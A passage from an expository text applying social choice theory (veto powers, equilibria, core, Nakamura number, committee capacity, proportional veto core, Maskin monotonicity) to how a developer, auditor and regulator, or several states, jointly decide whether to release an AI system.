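Suppose the auditor can veto r. By the second condition, the regulator cannot also veto r, so suppose the regulator can veto l, limited release. The developer and the regulator together share no member with the auditor, so they can't veto r either. Every set they can force therefore contains r, so they can never keep the auditor from reaching r, and {r} belongs to the auditor's sets in the polar. By the same argument, the developer and the auditor can never keep the regulator from reaching l, so {l} belongs to the regulator's sets in the polar.

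These two sets have no outcome in common, so the table fails the polar condition and has no Nash consistent representation. If the auditor likes r best and the regulator likes l best, whichever isn't getting its favourite can get it by changing its action. The same argument applies to any two parties and any two outcomes, because a party that can guarantee anything short of the full set can veto at least one outcome.

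One party can hold an individual veto. For example, the regulator might be able to block full release alone and to force any outcome with either partner, while the developer and the auditor can guarantee nothing without the regulator. This table meets both of Peleg's conditions, but it would let the regulator and the auditor make the developer release a system against its will.

Acceptability is a poor goal for deployment agreements, mainly because no acceptable procedure exists once an auditor or regulator has a veto alongside the developer's. The developer almost always has one, because it can decline to release its own system. The parties therefore have to accept that bad equilibria are possible and find other ways to avoid them.

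### Sen's liberal paradox

The result resembles Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem published in 1970. Sen used the older definition of rights, in which a person is decisive over a pair of outcomes. He proved that no rule for turning preferences into choices can, for all possible preferences, both respect such a right for two people and avoid outcomes that everyone likes less than some other outcome.

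Suppose the regulator is decisive between l and h, and the developer between r and h. The regulator ranks the outcomes h, l, r from best to worst, while the developer and the auditor rank them l, r, h. The regulator prefers h to l, so its right excludes l. The developer prefers r to h, so its right excludes h. All three prefer l to r, which excludes r, so no outcome remains.

If each party instead has the power to force a hold, these preferences don't create a conflict. The regulator forces a hold, which is efficient because it is the regulator's favourite outcome. The conflict is milder than Sen's when rights are treated as powers, because individual vetoes are then compatible with efficient equilibria, although they don't guarantee that every equilibrium is efficient. Peleg and Peters therefore call their results on efficient equilibria a "partial" resolution of the paradox.

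### Why refuse if you want to release?

In the signature vote, refusing is a dominated action for a party that prefers release, because signing does at least as well whatever the other two do, and better when they both sign. An unwanted hold is an equilibrium only if at least two parties choose this dominated action, which would be rather odd behaviour. If everyone avoids dominated actions, all three sign.

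This is a good reply when signing has no downside, but a real signature may have one even if no release follows. An auditor might have to finish an expensive report first, or accept legal liability for its findings. Suppose the auditor gains 10 from release and loses 1 by signing, whether or not release follows. Signing is then worthwhile only if the auditor thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that both of the others will sign. If each party expects the others to refuse, refusing is each party's best choice, and the unwanted hold no longer depends on dominated actions.

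Signing in turn, with each party seeing the earlier signatures, would help the parties reach a release. The last party will sign if the other two have, because its signature then secures a release worth more than the cost. The second party can foresee this and sign, and so can the first. Each must be confident that the later parties want a release, but none has to guess whether the others are signing simultaneously. A hold is still a Nash equilibrium, but it requires a party to plan to refuse even when its signature would bring about the release it wants. As shown earlier, the order of signing doesn't change anyone's veto.

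### Talking first

The parties can easily escape an unwanted hold if they can change their actions together. The developer, auditor and regulator could meet, discover that they all want a release, and agree to sign. Nobody would have a reason to break the agreement. Peleg and Peters argue that such communication is possible, and sometimes unavoidable, in many conflicts.

Three organisations negotiating over one system would probably discover that they agreed. They are more likely to miss it if they communicate only through formal filings, or if an auditor's independence rules restrict its contact with the developer. A simple remedy is to let any party call a second vote after a hold and require each refuser to state whether it would sign if the others did.

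Once coalitions can coordinate, though, they can also upset equilibria that no individual could upset alone. A strong equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no individual or coalition can gain by deviating. Dutta (1984), in *Effectivity Functions and Acceptable Game Forms*, proves that no acceptable game form has a strong equilibrium for every preference profile.

### A better equilibrium always exists

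Under some procedures, a bad equilibrium is never the only one. Peleg and Peters prove this for the procedure with plans, in which parties agree on an outcome and specify how they will respond if one of them backs out. Whenever that procedure has an equilibrium with outcome x, it also has one with an efficient outcome that every party likes at least as much as x.

In this procedure, x is an equilibrium outcome exactly when, for each party, the others can hold that party to outcomes it likes no better than x. Take an outcome z that everyone likes at least as much as x. The outcomes that a party likes no better than z include all those it likes no better than x. By monotonicity, the others can hold the party to this larger set too, so z is also an equilibrium outcome. If z isn't efficient, we can move to an outcome that everyone prefers and repeat the argument until no such improvement is left.

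This works even for tables in which everyone has a veto, as in the marriage example. It shows that the parties have something better to agree on and that no single party will want to back out of it. But it doesn't show them how to reach that agreement, so they still need to talk.

### Adding limited release

With three outcomes, avoiding dominated actions is no longer enough. In the simple procedure from the previous section in which any party can force a hold, each party names r, l or h, and the system is on hold unless all three name the same outcome. Suppose everyone ranks full release first, limited release second and a hold last.

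Naming r dominates naming h but not naming l, because if the other two parties name l, only l avoids a hold. So all three naming l is an equilibrium in which no party plays a dominated action, even though everyone would rather have r. This could easily happen if the parties all saw limited release as the natural compromise.

Bad equilibria are also more common under this procedure. All three parties naming h is an equilibrium under every profile, so there is a bad equilibrium whenever everyone prefers r to h or everyone prefers l to h. This holds for 46 of the 216 profiles without indifference, or about 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the signature vote.

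Sometimes there is no equilibrium without dominated actions. An example from Peleg and Peters can be read as a decision by a developer and an auditor. Each either refuses, or approves and writes down 0 or 1. If either refuses, the system is on hold. If both approve, matching numbers lead to full release and different numbers to limited release. The developer ranks full release first, limited release second and hold last, while the auditor ranks limited release first, full release second and hold last.

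If both approve, one always wants to change its number, as in matching pennies. If only one refuses, the one refusing would do better to approve. In the only equilibrium, both refuse, although both would prefer either kind of release. Refusing is dominated for both, so no equilibrium remains if they avoid dominated actions.

Talking doesn't solve this problem either. If the developer and the auditor agree on full release and both promise to write 0, the auditor can write 1 instead and get the limited release it prefers. If they agree on limited release, the developer has the same incentive to break its promise. They would need a way to make their promises binding.

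The fault lies in the procedure, since the two parties could have the same powers under a rule in which each names an outcome and any disagreement means a hold. Both naming r is then an equilibrium, because an auditor that switched to l would get a hold, and both naming l is an equilibrium for the same reason. The parties still have to settle on one kind of release, but neither gains by backing out of either. With two or three parties, the naming rule gives the same guarantee as the procedure with plans, which is that for every bad equilibrium there is also an efficient one that no party likes less. This guarantee holds for any number of outcomes, but not under every procedure.

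Drafters can also restore much of the argument from dominated actions by having each party name the most permissive outcome it will accept and letting the strictest answer decide. Any party can still force a hold, and only all three together can force either kind of release, so the table of powers is the same as under the naming rule. But if everyone ranks the outcomes r, l, h from best to worst, naming r is never worse than naming anything else, since naming l only removes the chance of a full release.

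Under this rule, a party can safely name its favourite outcome as long as it doesn't rank limited release last. A regulator that objects to limited release, like the one in the four-clause agreement, might rank it last. If its order is r, h, l, naming r could leave it with l when another party names l, while naming h guarantees its second choice. If all three parties had that ranking, each could sensibly name h and they would end up with a hold when all three would rather release, so they would still need to talk first.

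## Quotas, coalitions and partial control

Parties that can talk to each other can escape an unwanted hold together, but two of them can also coordinate to overturn an outcome that no party would have changed alone.

This can happen under the larger table that the lawyer read into the four-clause agreement. The developer and the auditor together can force full release (r), and the developer and the regulator can force limited release (l). The developer can force a hold (h) alone, and so can the auditor and the regulator together. Suppose the three have these preferences:

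| Party | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | l | r | h |
| Auditor | r | h | l |
| Regulator | h | l | r |

If the parties plan a hold, the developer and the auditor both prefer full release and can force it. If they plan a full release, the developer and the regulator both prefer limited release and can force that. If they plan a limited release, the auditor and the regulator both prefer a hold and can force one, which returns the parties to the first plan.

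### The core and strong equilibrium

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition is both able and unanimously willing to replace. Formally, a coalition T is able and willing to replace x if it is effective for some set B and every member of T prefers every outcome in B to x. In the example the core is empty, because for each outcome, a different pair is able and willing to replace it.

In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. The outcome is always in the core, because a coalition that could force a set of outcomes all its members preferred would have a reason to deviate. The core is empty for the preferences above, so no procedure with the lawyer's table has a strong equilibrium for them, although some of these procedures have a Nash equilibrium for all preferences.

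A table may have no stable procedure even if its core is never empty. An example is the veto without a fallback, where any party can block full release but only all three together can choose between l and h. Its core is never empty because smaller coalitions can do so little. Yet for most preferences, no procedure with that table has even a Nash equilibrium.

### Maximal and convex tables

A game form is strongly consistent if it has a strong equilibrium for every preference profile. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* shows that a table has a strongly consistent representation if and only if it is maximal and convex.

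A maximal table is superadditive and equal to its own polar, so whenever a coalition can't force the outcome into a set, the remaining parties can force it out. If neither group could, and one wanted the outcome inside the set while the other wanted it outside, the losing group could always change its actions and win, as in matching pennies, so there would be no equilibrium. A strong equilibrium for every profile therefore requires a maximal table.

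Convexity concerns coalitions that may share members. Suppose S is effective for B and T is effective for C. The table is convex if at least one of these statements is true for every such choice:

- All the members of S and T together are effective for B ∩ C.
- The members that S and T share are effective for B ∪ C.

If S and T share no members, only the first statement can hold, and the condition is the same as superadditivity. If they share members but B and C have no outcome in common, the shared members must be able to guarantee that the outcome is in B or C. The lawyer's table fails this requirement. The developer can force r with the auditor and l with the regulator, but it can't guarantee "r or l" on its own, because the auditor and the regulator can force a hold, which is part of the cycle above.

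The repaired veto in which any party can force a hold passes both tests. It is maximal, as the comparison of fallbacks showed. To check convexity, suppose S can force B and T can force C. If S and T are both smaller than the whole group, every set that either can force contains h. B ∩ C therefore contains h, so S and T together can force it. If S is the whole group, the members it shares with T are the members of T, who can force C and so can also force the larger set B ∪ C.

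The simple procedure for this table, where each party names an outcome and any disagreement means a hold, always has a strong equilibrium. When nobody is indifferent, some outcome is at least as good as a hold for every party, and no other outcome is better for all of them. If all three name it, any one or two parties can change the result only to a hold, which none of them prefers, and all three together can't switch to anything they all prefer.

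Convexity also holds for the other two repairs, one in which the developer picks the fallback and one in which any two parties can pick it. All three repairs therefore have procedures that withstand coalitions.

### When coalition members would cheat each other

A strong equilibrium must withstand every joint change of plan, even one that the coalition's members would immediately abandon. Keiding and Peleg study a milder requirement, coalition-proof equilibrium, in which a joint change rules out a plan only if the change is self-enforcing. A change by one party is always self-enforcing. A change by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if all its members gain and no smaller group inside it then has a self-enforcing change of its own.

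Applying the marriage procedure to the lawyer's table shows the difference. The developer takes Angelina's part and names r, l or neither. The auditor accepts or refuses full release, and the regulator accepts or refuses limited release. A refused release means a hold.

With the preferences above, suppose the auditor accepts, the regulator refuses, and the developer names r. The result is full release. The developer and the regulator would both rather have limited release, so they might agree that the developer will name l and the regulator will accept it. But if the developer names l, the regulator can still refuse and get a hold, which is the regulator's favourite outcome and the developer's worst. The agreement is therefore not self-enforcing. No other coalition has a self-enforcing change either, so full release is a coalition-proof equilibrium.

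Keiding and Peleg prove that a table has a representation with a coalition-proof equilibrium for every strict profile if and only if it is superadditive and maximal. Convexity is no longer necessary. In one example with four parties and four outcomes, party 1 can force any outcome with any one partner, and the other three can force any outcome without party 1. The core is empty for some preferences, but the table still has such a representation. A developer facing three outside reviewers could have party 1's powers.

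The general procedure exploits disagreements among the members of a deviating coalition. If everyone submits the same outcome and the same selection rule, that outcome happens. Otherwise, party 1's rule narrows the remaining outcomes based on which parties disagree with party 1. Where possible, it leaves a pair of outcomes over which these dissenters disagree. The dissenter who submitted the largest number then chooses among the outcomes left, so a dissenter who dislikes the choice could always have submitted a larger number. This proves that a procedure exists, but it is not a practical way to make a release decision.

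The weaker requirement is reasonable only if the parties can't make binding agreements. If the developer and the regulator could sign an enforceable contract for a limited release, the regulator's temptation to refuse wouldn't matter. Keiding and Peleg note that with binding agreements any improvement may disrupt the plan, so only strong equilibria remain.

### Approval by two out of three

Many committees use a quota, which lets any sufficiently large group of members decide. Suppose any two of the developer, auditor and regulator can force r, l or h. Their preferences are now:

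| Party | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | r | l | h |
| Auditor | l | h | r |
| Regulator | h | r | l |

The developer and the regulator prefer r to l, the developer and the auditor prefer l to h, and the auditor and the regulator prefer h to r. This is the Condorcet paradox, and again the core is empty. When nobody is indifferent, the paradox occurs in 12 of the 216 possible preference profiles.

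A chair might try to avoid the problem by holding two votes, the first between two outcomes and the second between the winner and the third outcome. If everyone votes honestly, the outcome that enters last always wins, so the chair decides the result by choosing the order. For example, if the committee compares r with l first, r wins and then loses to h. If it compares l with h first, l wins and then loses to r.

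Two-of-three approval is maximal, so it qualifies for a coalition-proof representation. It isn't convex, because the developer can force r with the auditor and l with the regulator, but can't guarantee anything alone.

### How many options can a committee handle?

A coalition is winning if it can force whichever outcome it chooses. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. When approval requires two of three parties, the number is 3, because any two pairs of parties share a member but no party belongs to all three pairs.

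If there are at least as many outcomes as the Nakamura number, some preferences empty the core. *On Strong Representations of Games by Social Choice Functions* (Holzman, 1986) describes this as a construction in the spirit of the voting paradox. The construction uses a smallest possible set of winning coalitions with no common member. It arranges the same number of outcomes in a circle and assigns each coalition one step around it. Every member of a coalition prefers the outcome at the end of the coalition's step to the one at the start. A party in every coalition would need a circular ranking, but each party is missing from at least one, so its ranking can break the circle there. Any extra outcomes go at the bottom of everyone's ranking.

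With n members and a quota of q, a winning coalition can leave out at most n − q members. The Nakamura number is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up. It is 3 for three-of-five approval and 5 for four-of-five.

This also explains why, as Dutta proved, a game form can't be both acceptable and strongly consistent. Acceptability means that no two disjoint coalitions can veto the same outcome, while strong consistency requires a maximal table. For any coalition and any outcome x, maximality means that if either the coalition or the outsiders can't force x, the other side can veto it. Acceptability doesn't let both sides veto x, so one side can force it. That side can force every other outcome too, because otherwise the two sides could force different outcomes at once. Every coalition is therefore either all-powerful or powerless, as under two-of-three approval. Unless one party is a dictator, such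 a committee has a Nakamura number of 3, so with three outcomes its core is empty for some preferences. The argument doesn't rule out game forms with a dictator or with only two outcomes.

Having fewer outcomes than the Nakamura number keeps the core from being empty, but a stable voting rule needs more. Peleg introduced the capacity of a committee in 1978, and Holzman worked out its value in *The capacity of a committee* (1986). The capacity is the largest number of outcomes for which some voting rule meets two requirements:

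- The coalitions that can force any outcome are exactly the winning ones.
- For every strict preference profile, some strong equilibrium has the same outcome as honest voting.

For a quota q greater than n/2 and less than n, the capacity is the whole part of

(n + 1)/(n − q + 1).

Three-of-five approval gives 6/3 = 2, so a five-member board that decides by simple majority can make a stable choice between release and hold but not among r, l and h. Four-of-five approval gives 6/2 = 3, which is just enough. With nine members the numbers are:

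| Signatures required | Nakamura number | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | None | No limit |

Raising the quota from 5 to 6 makes decisions harder without letting the board consider any more options.

Four-of-five approval shows why the capacity can be lower than the core suggests. With four options, the core is never empty. Suppose the members eliminate options one at a time, with two members needed to strike each. Two members strike the option they both like least. If the other three each have a different least favourite among the remaining options, no two of them agree on what to strike next, and the procedure is stuck. A different procedure would not avoid this problem, because Holzman proved that for committees without a veto player, the conditions that keep elimination from getting stuck are necessary for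 every such voting rule.

Unequal votes can lower the capacity further. Peleg and Holzman give an example with six members, three with two votes each and three with one, where a decision takes seven of the nine votes and blocking takes three. Its capacity is 2, whereas nine equal members with the same quota have a capacity of 3. With unequal votes, the power to block depends on who agrees with whom. Two members with two votes each and two with one vote each can form two blocking pairs if each pair has one member of each kind, but if the two larger members pair up, the other two can't block anything.

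### A signature that is always required

The limit disappears if one party, called a veto player, belongs to every winning coalition. There is then no Nakamura number, because all winning coalitions share a member, and nobody can replace the veto player's favourite outcome without its help. Peleg proved that these committees have a stable voting rule of the required kind for any number of outcomes.

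The earlier voting rule gives the developer two of the four votes, and the developer always gets its first choice if that is l or h. Requiring every signature spreads power more evenly, and the naming rule with a hold after any disagreement works for any number of release plans.

A veto player's signature must be necessary for every decision the committee can impose, including a decision to hold. Under the lawyer's table, no release can happen without the developer, but the developer is not a veto player because the auditor and the regulator can force a hold without it.

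### Striking out options

Successive elimination is a practical way to share power without giving anyone full control. It works like the earlier veto cards, with one card per member. An outcome's blocking coefficient is the number of members needed to strike it out, and the coefficients add up to one more than the number of members.

Peleg and Holzman's example has five members and three outcomes, each with a coefficient of 2. Any two members can block one outcome, a third adds nothing, and four can force whatever they like. In terms of a deployment board, the members' preferences are:

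| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | l | h |
| 2 | r | h | l |
| 3 and 4 | l | h | r |
| 5 | h | l | r |

Full release (r) is the only outcome that two members rank last, so it is eliminated first. If members 3 and 5 strike it, members 1, 2 and 4 are left. Members 1 and 4 prefer limited release (l) to a hold (h), so they strike h and the result is l. But if members 3 and 4 strike r, members 2 and 5 can strike l, and the result is h. In general, the core consists of exactly the outcomes that can survive some order of elimination, and here it is {l, h}.

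The limited release is stable because every member who struck an outcome prefers l to the outcome it struck. Suppose members 3 and 5 rank r last and members 1 and 4 rank h last. A coalition that wanted r couldn't include members 3 or 5, and their two votes are enough to block r. The same reasoning applies to h, which members 1 and 4 can block. When several outcomes can survive, the board can use any fixed rule to choose among them, such as taking the most cautious one.

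This also explains half of the capacity formula. For q members to have full power, each outcome needs a coefficient of at least n − q + 1. Since the coefficients add up to n + 1, there can be at most (n + 1)/(n − q + 1) outcomes.

The coefficients don't have to be equal. A five-member board could make full release easier to block than limited release, and a hold the hardest of all:

| Outcome | Members needed to block it | Members needed to force it |
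|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 5 |
| Limited release | 2 | 4 |
| Hold | 3 | 3 |

Because these coefficients add up to 6, the board always has a stable choice. A bare majority can hold the system, but a full release requires every member's agreement. This arrangement seems to suit deployment decisions better than a single quota, since a mistaken release may be much harder to undo than a mistaken hold.

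### Veto power in proportion to numbers

A larger body might prefer not to negotiate a coefficient for every outcome. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each coalition a share of veto power that depends only on its size. With n members and m outcomes, a coalition of k members can block

v(k) = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

outcomes, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the largest whole number below the coalition's proportional share, mk/n. The outcomes that remain after allowing for every coalition form the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that it is never empty.

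In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), a coalition blocks an outcome if its share of the members, plus the share of outcomes that everyone in the coalition likes better, is greater than 1.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) begins with a society of 100 people and three options. Suppose the options are full release, limited release and hold. 60 people rank them in that order, and the other 40 rank limited release first, hold second and full release last. A majority vote would choose full release. Under the proportional veto, a group can block an outcome if its share of the people, plus the share of outcomes its members all prefer to that one, is more than 1. The 40 can block full release, because they prefer both other outcomes to it and 2/5 + 2/3 is more than 1. The whole group can block hold, because everyone prefers limited release to it. The 60 can't block limited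 release, because they prefer only full release to it and 3/5 + 1/3 is less than 1, so limited release is the only outcome left.

A group of 100 people has more than 10³⁰ possible coalitions, too many to check one by one. Ianovski and Kondratev found an algorithm that determines whether any coalition blocks an outcome by computing the largest flow through a network. Its running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of people and outcomes.

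The core often contains several outcomes. If people in a large group rank a few options at random, it contains about half of the options on average. Moulin suggested choosing one by giving people veto tokens to use in turn, but the order of the turns can change the winner. Ianovski and Kondratev propose that everyone instead gradually removes their least favourite remaining option, all at the same time and speed. In the example, the 60 finish removing the hold first, when the 40 have removed two thirds of full release. The 60 then start removing limited release, but half of it is left when the 40 finish removing full release, so limited release wins.

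Proportional veto power has two drawbacks for deployment decisions. It treats a hold like any other outcome, so a large enough group can block it and compel some kind of release. It also depends on how the drafters count outcomes. With three parties and the outcomes r, l and h, two parties can block only one outcome, so they can't guarantee a hold. If the hold is split into a ninety-day hold and a permanent one, there are four outcomes, and two parties can block two of them, which is enough to rule out both kinds of release.

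Weights can fix the counting problem. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) allows unequal weights for both voters and options. Two versions of a hold could then share the weight of one, so splitting a hold would give nobody extra power. A regulator could also have more weight than an auditor.

*Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies a family of rules in which a single setting trades majority power against minority protection. It also reports that researchers have applied the proportional veto core to choosing wind farm sites and managing spent nuclear fuel. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea of a proportional veto to choosing several options at once, which is closer to the task of a body that decides which of many uses of a system to allow. *Finding Common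 Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) replaces the count of outcomes with a probability distribution over them, so it could cover release plans too numerous to list.

### Signature quotas for states

States that jointly set the rules for AI chips could use a quota too. In the hardware proposal discussed earlier, every approver must sign a new set of rules, but Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring k of n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote of its own.

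Aarne and Petrie expect a major state to accept this only if it has enough votes to block new rules alone. Without them, the other states could combine against it, for example by passing rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state. They might do this because of a political dispute, or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. To block alone, a state needs n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but that would leave the other states with the k votes needed to pass a rule.

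Suppose three major states have three votes each and a bloc of smaller states has one, for a total of ten. If new rules need seven votes, any two major states can impose them on the third with the bloc's help. Any three of the four voters can pass rules, but no two can, so the bloc has as much power as a major state despite its single vote. This voting system is equivalent to three-of-four approval, which has a capacity of 2 (5/2 rounded down), so the four can make a stable choice between two sets of rules but not among three.

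If the quota for new rules rises by one vote to eight, each of the three major states can block them alone. This makes all three veto players, so there is no limit on the number of rulesets they can consider. But the three have nine votes between them, so the bloc loses all its power because its vote never makes a difference.

Some states may prefer the lower quota. Aarne and Petrie note that letting a supermajority overrule a single state could guard against concentration of power, and that states might agree to this if they were unsure which of them it would later affect. Rules that restrict future rules could in principle protect a state in the minority, but it is hard to write "no ruleset may disadvantage a particular state" in terms a chip can check. Aarne and Petrie suggest making the smaller states' bloc a collective approver, so that its signature would also be required, regardless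 of how many votes it had.

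## Implementing a decision rule while keeping the vetoes

An agreement can aim to give each party certain powers or to produce the right decision, such as a release whenever everybody wants one. Economists who pursue the second aim start with a rule that picks an outcome for every preference profile, then look for a game form whose equilibria always produce that outcome. The two aims can conflict when several parties hold vetoes over release.

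### The consent rule

Suppose the only outcomes are release (r) and hold (h), and nobody is indifferent between them. The consent rule releases the system if every party prefers release, and otherwise holds it. A game form Nash-implements a rule if, for every preference profile, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the rule chooses, of which there may be several.

The signature vote has hold equilibria even when all three parties prefer release, so it doesn't implement the consent rule. It does implement a weaker rule that permits every outcome all parties like at least as much as a hold. This rule always permits a hold, and also permits a release that everyone prefers. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) discusses this weaker rule with any fixed status quo in place of the hold. When limited release (l) is also possible, the parties can implement the weaker rule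 with the procedure in which each names an outcome and any disagreement results in a hold. Parties who can accept the weaker rule can therefore keep their vetoes.

### Maskin monotonicity

The economist Eric Maskin showed that every Nash-implementable rule must satisfy a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the rule chooses x for some profile, and the parties' preferences then change so that, for each party, every outcome that was no better than x is still no better than x. The rule must still choose x. This condition applies to rules and is separate from the monotonicity of effectivity functions.

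The condition is necessary because an equilibrium with outcome x survives such a change. Before the change, no party could reach an outcome it preferred to x by acting alone. Afterward, each party can still reach only the same outcomes and still prefers none of them to x.

The rule that chooses the outcome ranked first by the most members fails this test. Suppose that on a board of seven, three members rank r first, two rank l first, and two rank the outcomes h, l, r from best to worst. The board chooses r. If the last two members change their ranking to l, h, r, no member has moved r down relative to any other outcome, but l now wins by four votes to three. So no procedure can Nash-implement this rule.

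The consent rule passes this test. It chooses r only if everyone prefers r, so r remains the choice as long as everyone still does. It chooses h only if some party prefers h, so h remains the choice as long as that party still does.

Implementing a decision rule is much harder with three outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom report a theorem about rules that always choose exactly one outcome and can choose at least three different ones. If all strict rankings are possible, such a rule is Nash-implementable only if one party always gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule can choose. Unless one party has that power, an implementable rule for r, l and h must sometimes permit more than one outcome or never choose one of the three.

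### "No veto power"

Maskin also proved that, with three or more parties, monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also satisfies no veto power, which requires it to choose any outcome that all parties, or all but one, rank first. The consent rule violates this condition because it chooses a hold when the regulator prefers a hold and the developer and the auditor prefer release.

Maskin's procedure shows why the condition is there. Each party describes everyone's preferences, which for the consent rule means listing the parties that object to release. Each party also names an outcome and a whole number.

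- If all the lists agree, the outcome is the one that the rule gives for that list.
- If only one party's list differs from the list that all the others submitted, that party can get the outcome it named, but only if the others' list implies that it likes this outcome no better than the rule's choice. Otherwise the rule's choice stands.
- In all other cases, the numbers select a party, as in Peleg's construction, and the outcome is whatever that party named.

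Honest lists are an equilibrium, since a lone dissenter can only get an outcome it likes no better. The danger is an equilibrium in which the lists disagree. Suppose the regulator is the lone dissenter. The developer or the auditor could then submit a third list, choose a number that selects itself, and get its favourite outcome. So in equilibrium, the outcome must already be the favourite of both. The no-veto-power condition guarantees that the rule chooses this outcome, whatever the regulator wants.

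The consent rule doesn't need this guarantee, because a lone dissenter can always get a hold. If the others' list contains an objector, the rule already chooses h. Otherwise, the list shows the dissenter as preferring r, so the procedure lets the dissenter have h. A release that the regulator opposes therefore can't be an equilibrium, and the procedure implements the consent rule for three or more parties.

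Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, replaced no veto power with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three or more parties. Maskin and Sjostrom explain it through "awkward" outcomes, which a lone dissenter must not be able to get. An outcome c is awkward for a party if, under some profile, three things are true:

- c is the best outcome that the party could get by dissenting;
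- everyone else ranks c first;
- the rule doesn't choose c.

If the dissenter could get c, it would be an equilibrium outcome that the rule forbids.

In one of Maskin's examples, his procedure can lead to an outcome that the rule doesn't permit. Applied to deployment, the rule permits r if a majority of three parties prefers r to h, and h if a majority prefers h to r. It permits l only if all three rank l first. Suppose that, according to the lists, the developer ranks the outcomes h, r, l and the other two prefer r to h, so the rule chooses r. Maskin's procedure would let the developer dissent and get l, which the lists rank below r for the developer. But if the developer's true ranking is h, l, r and the others rank l first, the developer will dissent and nobody will want to change the result. So l is an equilibrium outcome, although the rule doesn't permit it because the developer doesn't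 rank it first. The remedy is to stop the developer from getting l by dissenting.

We remove the awkward outcomes from what each dissenter can get, then repeat the monotonicity test, comparing x only with the outcomes that are left. With at least three parties and all strict rankings possible, a rule is Nash-implementable if and only if it passes this stricter test. The consent rule has no awkward outcomes, so ordinary Maskin monotonicity is enough for Nash implementation.

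Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, also drop the condition by letting the procedure use lotteries or hand out awards when the parties are not in equilibrium. Any Maskin monotonic rule for three or more parties is then implementable, and no lotteries or awards occur in equilibrium.

### Three parties choose 0 or 1

For three parties, a much simpler procedure implements the consent rule. Each party chooses 0 or 1 at the same time, and the system is released only if all three choices match.

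If all three choices match, any party can cause a hold by switching. If they don't, only the party that chose differently from the other two can cause a release by switching, because the choices would still not all match if either of the others switched. A release is therefore an equilibrium only if everyone prefers release, and a hold is an equilibrium only if the party that chose differently prefers a hold.

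The table lists the equilibria for all eight preference profiles, with the choices in the order developer, auditor, regulator.

| Parties that prefer a hold | Equilibria | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000, 111 | Release |
| Developer | 100, 011 | Hold |
| Auditor | 010, 101 | Hold |
| Regulator | 001, 110 | Hold |
| Developer and auditor | 100, 011, 010, 101 | Hold |
| Developer and regulator | 100, 011, 001, 110 | Hold |
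| Auditor and regulator | 010, 101, 001, 110 | Hold |
| All three | 100, 011, 010, 101, 001, 110 | Hold |

Every equilibrium gives the consent rule's outcome, and the unwanted hold has disappeared, but so have the individual vetoes. The regulator can't force a hold alone, because whether it chooses 0 or 1, the other two parties can choose the same number. Only two parties together can force a hold, by choosing different numbers.

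Suppose the regulator objects, while the developer and the auditor want a release and secretly toss a coin to decide which number they will both choose. The system then has a one in two chance of being released, whatever the regulator does. The regulator could be sure of a hold only if it knew the others' choices. When only the regulator objects, the equilibria are also vulnerable to coordination. At 001, for example, the developer and the auditor can get a release by both switching to 1.

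The procedure doesn't extend to four parties. If two choose 0 and two choose 1, no single party can make all the choices match, so the hold is an equilibrium even if everyone prefers release. Four parties could use Maskin's procedure instead, but it is far more cumbersome. Even with three parties, Maskin's procedure gives each party 48 submissions that differ in effect, compared with two in this one.

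### Restoring the vetoes

Suppose the drafters add a button that lets the developer force a hold, and another that lets the auditor do the same. Both parties can then veto release, and the unwanted hold from the signature vote returns, so no procedure that gives two parties this power can implement the consent rule.

With three parties, the procedure can't let even one party force a hold alone without allowing the unwanted hold. Suppose only the developer objects to release. An implementing procedure must then have an equilibrium with outcome h. The auditor prefers r but can't get it by changing its action, so the developer's and the regulator's actions must keep the outcome at h whatever the auditor does. The developer and the regulator are therefore effective for {h}. The same argument with the roles changed shows that every pair is effective for {h}. If the regulator could also force a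 hold alone, then the regulator could block release, the developer and the auditor together could separately block it, and the unwanted hold would be possible again.

Any procedure that implements the consent rule for three parties therefore has to remove every individual veto, so the conflict isn't specific to the odd procedure with 0 and 1. In exchange, each party gets a prediction that the result will respect its objection if everyone plays an equilibrium. An auditor that wants protection from other people's mistakes would be right to prefer the veto.

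### Why two parties can't do it

Suppose only the developer and the auditor choose 0 or 1, and matching choices mean release. If one wants a release and the other a hold, they are playing matching pennies, so there is no equilibrium.

Other two-party procedures fail as well. When only the developer objects, the auditor must be unable to change the hold, so the developer must be able to force a hold alone. For the same reason, the auditor must be able to force a hold alone when only the auditor objects. But if both have this power, the unwanted hold can occur again.

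Maskin's procedure fails with two parties because it depends on identifying a lone dissenter. When two of three lists agree, the party with the different list is the dissenter, but when two parties submit different lists, either could have departed from the agreement. If the two parties may have any strict rankings, every procedure that implements a rule that always chooses efficient outcomes is acceptable, and, as noted earlier, an acceptable procedure for two parties makes one of them all-powerful.

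### Constitutional implementation

Suppose the parties want a procedure that implements their rule and also respects a given distribution of power. *Constitutional implementation* (Peleg and Winter, 2002) compares the effectivity function of the procedure with that of the rule itself. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes under the rule if some preferences of its members make the rule choose only outcomes in that set, whatever the others prefer. Under the consent rule, a single party that prefers a hold produces one, so every party is effective for {h}.

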